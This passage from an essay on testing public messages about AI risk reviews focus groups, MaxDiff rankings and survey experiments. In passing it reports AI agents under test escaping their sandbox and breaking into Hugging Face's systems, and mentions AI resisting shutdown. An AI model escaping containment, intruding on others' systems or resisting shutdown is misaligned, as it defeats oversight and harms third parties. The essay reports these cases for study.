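The right fix depends on why conservatives reacted as they did. If they distrusted the speakers, a retired general might do better with the same warning. If they wanted evidence, changing the speaker wouldn't help much.

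For the August script, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with evidence from a July 2026 incident. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change in the script had a "sizable persuasive effect".

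Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script that argued against regulation, and it did badly. Participants didn't believe many of its claims about rapid gains in health, longevity, food production and the economy. They also doubted that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use or serve as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Engagious itself calls these arguments weak, so the safety script's success against them is little evidence of how it would do against a good opponent. The CBS News survey suggests that an opponent who promised fewer dramatic benefits and talked more about outpacing China might do considerably better.

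### Was it the Hugging Face story?

The story is the most likely reason for the better reception in August. A documented break-in is a better reason to worry than a prediction, and participants' comments were about the story. But comparing the rounds can't show that the story caused the improvement or how large its effect was.

Engagious made other changes besides adding the story. It replaced the claim that AI is making people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better, so listeners may have been more receptive by the time they heard about the catastrophic risks. The August script's admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction may also have preempted an objection. If conservatives disliked hearing from Musk, Altman and Amodei, removing the executives might have improved the script even if nothing had replaced them. Other news between the rounds could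 have contributed too, although most participants didn't know about the Hugging Face incident, so coverage of it probably hadn't already changed their minds.

The study also had no control group. People who spend an evening discussing the dangers of AI may become more worried whatever the video contained, or may say what they think the moderator wants to hear. A control group that watched a different video and discussed AI for just as long would show how much of the change came from the session rather than the video.

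Small groups can produce apparent improvements by chance, and Engagious doesn't report how many people took part or what scores they gave. Suppose half of all conservatives find both versions of a script convincing. If one random group of ten hears the old version and another hears the new one, the second group will contain at least three more convinced people than the first about 13% of the time. A researcher who saw four convinced people in July and seven in August could easily credit the rewrite for the increase.

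That calculation assumes participants make up their minds independently, which they don't. Engagious acknowledges that one or two dominant participants in a focus group can sway or silence the others. If the first person to speak in August called the break-in terrifying, several others might have agreed out of politeness. Separating liberals from conservatives lets people speak without starting a partisan argument, but it also groups them with people likely to share and reinforce their reactions.

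To estimate how much information is lost this way, statisticians divide the number of participants by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between groups. With four groups of ten and a *ρ* of 0.2, the 40 participants provide about as much information as 14 people interviewed separately.

Dialsmith, which merged with another company to form Engagious, claims that dials eliminate groupthink because people answer privately before the discussion. That is a fair reason to trust the dial scores more than the discussion. But dials don't prevent groupthink in what people say afterwards, and people who watch a video in the same room can still hear each other laugh or gasp.

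Finally, Engagious didn't report questioning participants again after the sessions. Their horror might fade within days, or it might make them notice every later story about AI escaping control. A campaign that wants lasting support needs to know which happens, and the sessions can't show that.

Researchers could test the main claim with a fairly simple experiment that randomly assigns people to one of four versions of the August script, containing the executives' warnings, the Hugging Face story, both or neither. The rest of the script would stay the same. If the version with neither did as well as the version with only the story, the improvement came from removing the executives or from another edit. The version with both is worth including because Engagious never tried it, and the warnings may sound less like conjecture after a real incident.

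### Can anyone tell which message will persuade?

These flaws would matter less if experienced campaigners could recognise a persuasive message. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they can. The researchers collected 172 messages that practitioners had used on 21 issues, including marijuana legalisation, student debt and border security. In a survey experiment with 23,167 people, some read messages on three issues and a control group read none. The researchers estimated each message's effect by comparing the groups' opinions.

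Researchers asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the effects of messages. Both groups did barely better than chance, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Among the practitioners, 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages, but neither experience nor expertise on an issue improved their predictions. Members of the public overestimated how easily other people change their minds, but once the researchers accounted for this, practitioners had no meaningful advantage.

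This finding is a good reason to distrust a consultant who reads two drafts about AI risk and confidently picks the more persuasive one. Practitioners may still know something about persuasion, since nobody can rank messages on the same issue well if their effects are nearly equal. Practitioners might also predict better after watching a focus group, which the study didn't test.

Experts did somewhat better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, in which 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages would affect Republicans' and Democrats' willingness to wear masks. Their predictions correlated with the results, and academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, but every group overestimated the effects. Seven messages on one subject are also much weaker evidence about practitioners' general ability than 172 messages on 21 subjects.

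In focus groups, listeners say how convincing they themselves find a message. Researchers disagree about how useful these ratings are. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, which combined 40 results, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes, and concluded that such ratings are useful for developing campaigns.

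But that correlation is calculated across people, and a campaign needs to know which message is more persuasive. Someone who already supports AI regulation will tend to like any message in favour of it and to report more support afterwards. This can produce a strong correlation even if the less persuasive message gets higher ratings. In the following invented example, three people see each message and give both answers on a scale from 0 to 10.

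| | How convincing was it? | Support for safety tests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Message A | 9, 6, 3 (average 6) | 7, 4, 1 (average 4) |
| Message B | 8, 5, 2 (average 5) | 9, 6, 3 (average 6) |

The two answers have a correlation of about 0.83 across all six people, yet message A gets higher ratings while message B leaves people more supportive. With only three people per message, chance could explain the difference in support, but the same pattern could occur with thousands of people.

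Studies of COVID-19 messages illustrate the problem. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* describes two pre-tests in which people rated several messages as significantly more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then tested four messages on separate, randomly assigned groups. All four increased people's intention to follow health guidelines compared with seeing no message, but none consistently did better than a standard public health message. One seemed to do better at first, but showed no significant advantage when the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later. They suggest that the first result may have been a false positive, or that Americans' views of the pandemic had hardened. Engagious also held its two rounds about two weeks apart, but without random assignment.

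No published study appears to have compared people's reactions in a focus group with their attitudes weeks later. The nearest evidence comes from surveys about vaping. *Effects of Vaping Prevention Messages on Electronic Vapor Product Beliefs* reports a trial with 569 people aged 18 to 24 in Vermont. The researchers randomly assigned 295 to see eight messages about the harms of vaping and 274 to see eight about sun safety, then surveyed both groups again after a month. People reacted well to the vaping messages, but the researchers found no effect on beliefs, perceived harm or behaviour in the full sample.

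Within the vaping group, people who rated the messages as more effective were less likely to intend to try cigarettes a month later. But people with no interest in smoking may rate such messages higher, so this doesn't show that the messages discouraged them from smoking. Warnings about AI could work differently, because most young adults have heard a great deal about vaping, while most of Engagious' participants had never heard of the Hugging Face incident. Still, the trial shows that messages can be well received without measurably changing opinions.

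### Finding things worth testing

Focus groups are much easier to justify when researchers use them to find candidate messages and use another test to choose among them. Kromatic makes this distinction, saying that the method deserves scepticism because people so often use it to confirm a design they already have. An objection can be worth answering even if only one participant raises it, and researchers can later use a survey to measure how common it is.

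Participants in Engagious' sessions raised several objections that a message writer could use. The claim that AI is making people dumber failed because AI users didn't think it was making *them* dumber. But participants worried about AI's effects on children's education and development, so a version about children might succeed. A writer who saw only the original message's low score might have dropped the subject.

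Conservatives who mistrusted bureaucracy were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation". This suggests testing "companies must be able to switch their AI off" against "the government should regulate AI". Liberals also liked the specific measures, but some expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them incompetently. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. A message for liberals could say who would enforce the rules and what the penalty would be for breaking them.

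Some conservative men worried that if the US regulated itself, nothing would restrain China. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, so a writer could propose a treaty alongside domestic rules instead of avoiding the subject of China.

Open-ended surveys can also collect people's own words, without the influence of a group. Between 23 March and 3 April 2026, Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 US adults open questions about AI and recorded their spoken answers. A sample that large gives a much better idea of how common a worry is than a few focus groups do. But researchers listening to a recording can't ask what someone meant by "control", so a team that wants to find misreadings still needs some live conversations.

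The two methods work well together. *UK Compass* combined focus groups with a survey of 2,774 UK adults and real-time testing of five policy messages. A campaign on AI risk with a smaller budget could collect objections from a few focus groups, write a reply to each, and ask a larger sample which replies they find most and least compelling.

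## Ranking messages by forced choice

When people rate messages one at a time, the messages often score nearly the same, as the six risks did in Bryson Gillette's survey. Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, separates the messages by making people choose. Respondents see a few messages at once, pick the most and least compelling, and repeat this with other combinations until researchers can rank the whole list.

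*From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a MaxDiff test of messages about AI risk. The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to raise public concern about AI, worked on the paper with the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They surveyed 1,063 people across the US on 20 and 21 October 2025, and concluded that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". The test is good evidence of which messages these people preferred, but much weaker evidence for that conclusion.

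### From choices to scores

The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the messages similar in length so that people wouldn't favour one for being longer or shorter. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random.

If someone sees messages A, B, C and D and picks A as the most compelling and D as the least, the researchers learn that A beats the other three and that B and C both beat D. That settles five of the six pairs, all but B against C. Fifteen such questions give up to 75 comparisons per person and take much less effort than putting 18 messages in order.

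The simplest score for a message is the number of times people picked it as most compelling, minus the number of times they picked it as least compelling, divided by the number of times it appeared. In this test, each message appeared about 3,543 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18). A message that people picked as most compelling 1,100 times and as least compelling 700 times would score (1,100 − 700) / 3,543, or about +0.11. Researchers often use a statistical model instead, but like the simple score, it measures how messages compare with one another.

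Forced choice also prevents a problem with focus group ratings, where someone's general enthusiasm for AI regulation can raise the scores of all the messages in favour of it. Even someone who likes every message has to pick a worst one.

### Jobs first, existential risk last

| Theme | Overall result | Where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | First | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Second | Women, people aged 65 and over |
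| Weapons of mass destruction | Third | Trump voters, the oldest people |
| Inequality | Below average | Ages 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Below average | Ages 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Last | Ages 18 to 24, where it came fourth |

The three messages about children had more similar scores than the messages in any other theme, so the theme's success probably didn't depend on the wording of a single message. The theme also came second among people without children.

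One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's average. Without it, the average was zero. The researchers infer that people picked each of the other two messages as best about as often as worst, but the average would also be zero if people liked one as much as they disliked the other.

Leaving out the worst message makes any theme look better. The paper does this only for mental health, so the adjusted figure isn't fairly comparable with the one for existential risk, which a bad message might also be lowering.

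In the detailed results of *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The results are less uniform than the paper's abstract suggests, which says that existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics". The Centre for Future Generations repeats the abstract's claim in its summary of the paper.

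That exception may be due to chance. About 12% of US adults are that young, so the group probably had about 125 people. A theme's average score in a group of that size has a margin of error of at least 0.04, which could easily change its rank if the bottom three themes were close together. The result gives a campaign aimed at students a reason to run its own test, but it isn't strong enough evidence that extinction messages suit young people.

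Differences between groups are also easy to misread because each group's scores only compare the messages with each other within that group. Suppose a message about weapons raises support for regulation by 3 percentage points among Trump voters and 5 points among other voters, while a message about inequality raises it by 1 point and 8 points, respectively. The weapons message would rank higher among Trump voters, even though it persuades them less than it persuades other voters.

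### Why last place doesn't mean ineffective

Every MaxDiff question adds one "most" and one "least" to the totals, so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores sum to zero. Unless they all tie, at least one message must then have a negative score, even if every message is highly persuasive.

In the following invented example, two campaigns each test four messages. Respondents see all four and always correctly pick the ones that persuade them most and least. The effects are changes in support for regulation, in percentage points.

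| Message | Effect in campaign A | Effect in campaign B | MaxDiff score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +9 | +2 | +1 |
| Children | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| Weapons | +7 | −1 | 0 |
| Extinction | +6 | −5 | −1 |

MaxDiff gives the two campaigns' extinction messages the same score, although campaign A could use its message with good results and campaign B's would drive people away. Even campaign A's worst message is more persuasive than campaign B's best one. To tell these situations apart, researchers need a control group that sees no message.

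A message can also have a low average score even though a minority of people are keen on it. If people picked a message as most compelling 900 times and as least compelling 1,500 times, its score would be −0.17, but it would still have been the favourite in about 25% of its appearances, the same share as if people chose at random. That may be enough for a petition, which can succeed if some people sign and everyone else is indifferent. It's a worse sign for a referendum, where the people who dislike the message also vote.

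The test's other weakness is that it represents each theme with only three sentences. Suppose that messages on the same theme typically score 0.10 above or below the average of all possible messages on that theme. An average of three messages would then typically be off by about 0.06 (0.10 / √3), and the gap between two themes by about 0.08. The typical sampling error in one message's score from surveying 1,063 people is much smaller, about 0.01 to 0.02. Surveying ten times as many people would reduce only this sampling error.

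The researchers acknowledge that they could test only a few of the possible messages, but they conclude that the theme matters more than the tactic, such as stating a risk, appealing to what others think, or telling a story. All three messages about children did well, which supports this conclusion. The therapist message is evidence against it, because that one story changed the result for its whole theme.

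How well existential risk performs may depend especially on the message used to present it. None of the 18 messages could have used the Hugging Face break-in, the example that Engagious credits with making catastrophic risks plausible, because it happened nine months after the MaxDiff survey.

Respondents also had to judge which messages would move them. The paper says the aim was to find the messages most likely to make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. But it describes respondents as choosing the most "compelling" message, and people may find a message compelling without doing anything about it. The researchers didn't measure anyone's opinions before and after a message, offer a petition to sign, or contact respondents later. People may predict their own reactions better than the public predicted other people's in Broockman and colleagues' study,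 but this test can't show whether they do.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that Seismic said its research found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among potential concerns. If Seismic meant the MaxDiff test, that claim differs from what the test measured, because respondents chose between messages rather than listing what worried them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI. The same poll found much more worry about people using AI to harm others, so existential risk could easily lose a forced choice while still worrying most of the public.

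The paper does offer some evidence of what people look up without a pollster's prompting. Worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but were rare even then. The international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on these searches. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more sharply in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at about the same time.

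This suggests the story of a child's death can interest people in regulation when expert warnings don't. But this compares a death with a statement and a conference, so the difference could come from the type of event rather than the theme. A fairer comparison would be with searches after an incident in which an AI system escaped control. The researchers caution that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting mobilisation.

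They also suggest psychological reasons why extinction messages might fail, such as people's tendency to avoid reminders of death, but say they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

### People who worry about jobs may not act

Seismic's focus groups suggest that the jobs messages may not lead to political action, even though they won the forced choice. Participants cared deeply about work, and often talked about respect and about being replaceable. But they rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who thinks this way could pick a jobs message as the most compelling of four and then sign up for a course instead of writing to Congress.

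A campaign could try to supply the missing connection by replacing "AI could take your job," which leaves readers to cope alone, with "Your employer can replace you with AI without telling you first, and Congress could change that," which identifies a decision that employers make and Congress could alter. The focus groups show only where the difficulty might lie, so it is worth testing whether the second version leads to more action.

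The children theme may have less of this problem. Participants repeatedly brought up Raine and Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who also died by suicide, as examples of the worst that could happen. A parent can't protect her child from that danger by retraining, although she might respond by taking away the child's phone.

Seismic Foundation had already measured people's worries in a larger survey, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which polled more than 10,000 people in the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. It found that 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about AI causing mass unemployment. People who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with the current rules by three to one. Yet *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a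 problem. The researchers base their strategy on this ranking. If few people care about AI as an issue in itself, a campaign can attach it to issues they already care about.

The relative importance of those issues may vary by country. Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* (2026) ("AI is expected to make almost everything worse") reports a survey of 2,013 people in Sweden that the think tank ran with Seismic in March 2026. Swedes were more pessimistic about AI's effects than people in the five countries surveyed earlier, and more of them worried that it would increase unemployment. Women were more pessimistic than men on nearly every issue, but the two were equally pessimistic about unemployment. This makes jobs a promising theme for a Swedish campaign aimed at both sexes, but it doesn't show that a jobs message would win a MaxDiff test there. The nine months between the surveys could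 also explain some of the difference between Sweden and the other countries.

Seismic also used its five-country survey to look for people who might act. For each of 15 pairs of opposing statements, respondents marked where they stood between the two, and a clustering algorithm sorted them into 20 groups with similar answers. The researchers then selected five groups that were more willing to take civic action and either more concerned about AI or more inclined to feel that it threatened their jobs. They recommend starting with two of these groups.

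The first group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", use AI enthusiastically but are twice as likely as average to say that it could soon do almost everything in their job, so they are an obvious audience for a message about work. In focus groups, they also talked about AI as part of a wider loss of control, and one person from Illinois complained that "the tech bros" just see dollar signs. This somewhat supports the idea that people hear "loss of control" as a complaint about who has power, although the paper doesn't report that anyone asked them about the phrase.

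The second group, the "World Guardians", worry more about society than about themselves and feel that their own jobs are relatively safe. "AI could take your job" may be a poor message for them, even if it does well with the general public. The paper reports the MaxDiff rankings by demographic group, so the rankings don't show which theme would rank highest among the paper's main targets for mobilisation.

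Mobilising people may also not produce the policies a campaign is seeking. The researchers hope that public pressure over jobs and children will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They concede that it might produce only age limits for chatbots. A campaign focused mainly on extinction could therefore win public support with its best-ranked message but get a law that does little to prevent extinction.

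### Choosing what to test next

An organisation that has to pick one of these 18 messages for the general US public, and has no time for another test, can reasonably follow the ranking and choose one about jobs or children. The ranking also shows that existential risk messages like these three are a poor default when people can compare them with messages about more familiar harms.

It doesn't justify dropping the theme, particularly since a campaign rarely shows people four messages side by side. Someone who sees a video about extinction on her phone is deciding whether to keep watching, not whether she would prefer a video about jobs.

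A team that runs its own MaxDiff test can fix some of these problems without adding respondents or questions. If it tests six messages per theme instead of three, a theme's average depends less on the particular sentences, and the error from that source falls by about 29%. But each message then appears half as often, about 1,772 times, so the margin of error on a single message's score rises from at least 0.02 to at least 0.03. The change is worthwhile if the team wants to learn about themes, but not if it only wants to find the best sentence.

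Researchers can also follow each set of four with the question "Would all, some or none of these make you sign a petition?" This lets people say that even the best message wouldn't persuade them, or that even the worst would. People are still predicting their own behavior, though, and may overstate how readily they would act. Researchers could offer a real petition at the end to see how many people sign, but they couldn't tell which message was responsible, because everyone would have seen a mixture by then.

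The shortlist for the next test should include the best message from each theme the campaign cares about, even a theme that came last. If the team takes only the overall winners, it may test three versions of the same warning about jobs and never find out whether its best message about extinction persuades people.

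## Randomised experiments on AI risk messages

Ratings and forced choices rely on people's guesses about how much a message changed their minds. A survey experiment estimates the average change by comparing people who read the message with a control group who didn't. Because researchers randomly choose who reads the message, the two groups start out alike, on average, in their politics, knowledge of AI and everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure.

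Random assignment doesn't stop readers from guessing which answer the researchers hope for. If the control group reads nothing, rather than a neutral text about AI, the measured effect of a message also includes the effect of simply thinking about AI for a minute.

### Headlines about catastrophe

Critics say that extinction warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim on 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

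In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to see five headlines about existential risks, five about immediate harms, five about AI's benefits, or none. A few opening lines followed each headline. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the three sets would differ in content rather than tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, mainly on whether AI could cause them (capability), how likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the answers. Its last column gives the p-value, which is small when chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

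| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
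| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough for three or four to pass the 5% threshold by chance.

Headlines about catastrophe made people more willing to believe that AI could cause one, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from AI's immediate harms, their effects on ratings of those harms should be negative. Only the May effect on impact was negative, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. In June, with a larger sample, the effect was positive. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points out of ten for the June estimate, so any distraction effect is probably very small.

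This result is good evidence against the claim that extinction headlines make ordinary readers dismiss bias or job losses. But the complaint about distraction also concerns journalists, legislators and research funders, and a survey of headline readers can't measure how those people spend their time or money.

University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* summarises the experiments as showing that people worry much more about present risks than about future catastrophes. The ratings are more specific. Participants thought existential risks less likely than immediate ones, and AI less capable of causing them, but they rated the impact about the same. This suggests that a campaign about extinction has more to gain from explaining how it could happen than from describing how terrible it would be. (It's odd that catastrophe didn't score far higher on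 impact than biased software. People may not take such scales very literally.)

### A sentence or a whole article

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) combined one-sentence messages with pictures and measured Americans' support for developing, funding and banning AI. Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read that it brings many dangers and could end humanity, 59% among those who read that it can improve lives, and 58% among those who read neither message.

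A 2025 experiment in the journal *Science Communication* used much longer texts. In May 2024, the researchers randomly assigned US adults to read a mock news article about AI's risks (405 words), one about its benefits (426 words), or neither. Everyone first saw a one-sentence definition of AI. The two articles covered the same subjects, including health care, public safety and education. On education, for example, the benefits article described teaching tailored to each student, and the risks article raised the possibility that students might stop learning to write.

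| Outcome (scale from 1 to 7) | Risks article | Benefits article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | −0.80 | +0.40 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | −0.67 | +0.24 |
| Support for developing AI | −0.67 | +0.24 |
| Importance of federal regulation | +0.21 | no clear effect |
| Scientists should understand the problems before releasing more AI | +0.31 | no clear effect |

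(The second and third rows have identical figures in the published text too, so one pair may be a copying error.)

The risks article changed people's view of AI almost four times as much as it changed their view of regulation. A campaign that measured only general attitudes to AI would have greatly overestimated how much the article could increase support for a bill in Congress. The effect on views of regulation may have been smaller because most people already wanted regulation, or because some readers who turned against AI didn't trust the government to regulate it, but the experiment can't show which.

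The experiment also can't show which warning changed people's opinions, because the article combined warnings about surveillance, job losses, medical errors and unfeeling robots. Hou and colleagues' experiment with a "Doomsday" packet had the same limitation. Both experiments are evidence that a page or more of warnings can shift opinions within minutes, but neither helps a campaign choose between a message about jobs and one about extinction.

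The effect sizes are less certain because the researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. The control group had no article to read, so this check removed impatient people only from the other groups. The final analysis included 877 readers of the risks article and 829 of the benefits article, compared with 1,330 people in the control group. If the groups started out equal in size, more than a third of the readers dropped out or failed a check, but the researchers may have made the control group larger on purpose. It would be safer to test everyone's attention before assigning them to groups, and then keep everyone who was assigned.

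### Metaphors and values

The FrameWorks Institute's 2026 recommendations draw on interviews, focus groups and surveys with 8,255 people. Of these, 7,867 took part in three survey experiments, which the institute says ran between July 2022 and March 2023. ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period, so many participants had never used a chatbot. Some of the messages might do better or worse now.

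In the three experiments, the researchers tested 32 short messages, mostly about bias in AI. Participants either read one message for at least 30 seconds or read no message. They then answered questions about bias, misconceptions about AI, policies, how much the issue mattered to them, and whether society could fix it. The researchers converted the answers to 100-point scales.

One pair of messages used the metaphor of an echo. One message described AI as echoing society's biases, and the other described it as echoing the interests of powerful people. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 1.75 higher than in the control group after the message about society's biases, a difference too small to rule out chance, and 6.50 higher after the message about powerful people. The institute therefore advises communicators to combine the echo metaphor with a message about power.

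But one message beating the control group when the other didn't is weak evidence that the first beats the second. The relevant number is the gap between them, 4.75. Each of the 15 groups in that experiment had about 225 people. If the figures are points on the 100-point scale and the standard deviation was 25, the gap's margin of error is about 4.6 points. Adding power might make the metaphor 9 points better or hardly change it.

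The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. Testing 32 messages on five sets of questions makes at least 160 comparisons with a control group. If none of the messages worked, about eight comparisons would be expected to pass the 5% threshold by chance, and about 16 would pass the 10% threshold. The institute reports effects that pass only the 10% threshold as "marginal". One marginal effect is that a metaphor of AI "amplifying" bias made people more likely to agree that biased AI causes harm (+3.57). The institute says it doesn't usually base recommendations on marginal effects alone, and it looked for the same patterns in interviews and focus groups. Unlike Hoes and Gilardi, it doesn't describe any adjustment for the number of tests.

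The results that the institute graphs all concern understanding. None shows that a message increased support for a policy, although the surveys asked about several, including independent audits and a right to sue companies whose AI causes harm. Some messages also nearly gave people the answers. For example, the justice message said that AI disproportionately harms Black, Brown and low-income communities, and the survey then asked whether biased AI disproportionately affects people of colour. Agreement shows that readers took in the claim and were willing to repeat it. Support for a law that the message never mentioned would be stronger evidence of persuasion.

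Before borrowing a message that tested well, a campaign also has to check what the testers were trying to achieve. The FrameWorks Institute recommends saying that AI isn't aware or conscious like humans. In its interviews, this reassured people who had thought that AI might one day take over, which the institute counts as a success because it wants people to discuss bias instead. A group that warns about loss of control would count that result as a failure, and would also consider the reassurance mistaken, because a system doesn't have to be conscious to resist being shut down.

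### Studies without a control group

Some researchers survey the same people before and after a message, without a control group. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to make the public more aware of threats to human survival, did this in April 2023 with 350 Americans. Participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century. They then read or watched one of seven media items about AI, with 50 people per item, and answered the same question again.

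After an item from The Economist, 52% of participants added AI to their list or moved it higher. The figure was 48% for CNN, CNBC and a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting advanced AI, and around 30% for two Fox News items. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item.

Someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction is likely to write "AI" when asked the same question again, even if the video hasn't persuaded them, because the subject is fresh in their mind and the purpose of the survey is obvious. The 52% also counts everyone who moved AI up without subtracting those who moved it down. If a fifth of people changed their answer at random when asked again, half of them upwards, a video with no effect would appear to raise awareness in 10% of viewers. A control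 group would show how many people move AI up without seeing the video.

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets have more influence, since more than 80% of participants trusted The Economist and fewer than two-thirds trusted Fox News. That's plausible, but the 22-point gap between the best and worst items has a margin of error of about 19 points, and picking the extremes of seven items adds further uncertainty. The items also differed in length, format and speaker.

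The surveys are more useful as a record of how public awareness changed. Before seeing any media item, 12.3% of participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction, up from 6.9% in the Observatory's first round in December 2022. The Observatory calls this growth of 178%, but the increase is 78%. Publicity about ChatGPT may explain the change, although the samples also differed, since the first round included Dutch participants.

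A more recent before-and-after study took place at a public lecture at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They matched the before and after survey answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended.

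Before and after the talk, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority had little room to grow, and rose from 93% to 96%.

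Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the shift, meaning that the observed split is 3,734 times as probable if each change has a 29 in 35 chance of being upward as it would be if up and down were equally likely. This rules out people changing their answers at random, but not social pressure to report a higher risk, which the researchers acknowledge attendees may have felt even though the survey was anonymous.

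Estimates rose most among newcomers to the subject. The increase was 12 percentage points among people who had previously heard a little about it, 10 among those who had heard a moderate amount and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. Estimates fell by 4 points among the ten self-described experts, but only two of them changed their answer. However, the researchers asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People who found the talk eye-opening may have concluded that they had known little before, which would produce the same pattern even if real newcomers were no easier to persuade.

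This shows that people who choose to attend such an evening, and who stay to fill in a second survey, tend to leave with higher estimates. It is very weak evidence of how the general public would react, because the audience started out around 50%, while the median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. If the next event has a waiting list, the organisers can run it as an experiment. With 400 sign-ups for 200 seats, for example, they can allocate the seats by lottery, survey all 400 people the day after, and compare everyone who won a seat, including those who stayed at home, with everyone who didn't.

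### How many people a test needs

Most disappointing message tests are too small for the question. The number of people required in each group is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *SD*² / *d*²

where *SD* is the standard deviation of the answers and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold. The 0.84 comes from choosing 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists.

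A hypothetical experiment measures support for AI safety rules on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25. Compared with no message, one message raises support by 6 points and another by 4. Detecting the 6-point effect requires about 272 people per group. Detecting the 2-point difference between the messages requires about 2,450 per group, because the required sample quadruples each time the difference halves.

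| Difference to detect | People per group | With a measure taken beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 272 | 98 |
| 4 points | 613 | 221 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | 882 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 3,528 |

The cheapest way to reduce the cost of the experiment, shown in the last column, is to ask people how much they support regulation before they read a message. Most of the variation in answers exists by then, because people already differ in their support. Researchers can predict each person's later answer from the earlier one, then compare the groups on the difference between actual and predicted answers. When the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the earlier one accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variation in the later one, so the test needs only 36% as many people.

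Participants who are asked the same question twice within ten minutes may repeat their first answer to look consistent, or work out what the test is about. These problems affect both groups, so, unlike in the before-and-after studies, they can't create an effect where there is none unless the message makes the test's purpose clearer to one group than to the other. Researchers can reduce them by asking the first question a few days earlier, or by hiding it among questions about other issues.

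### How far apart messages are

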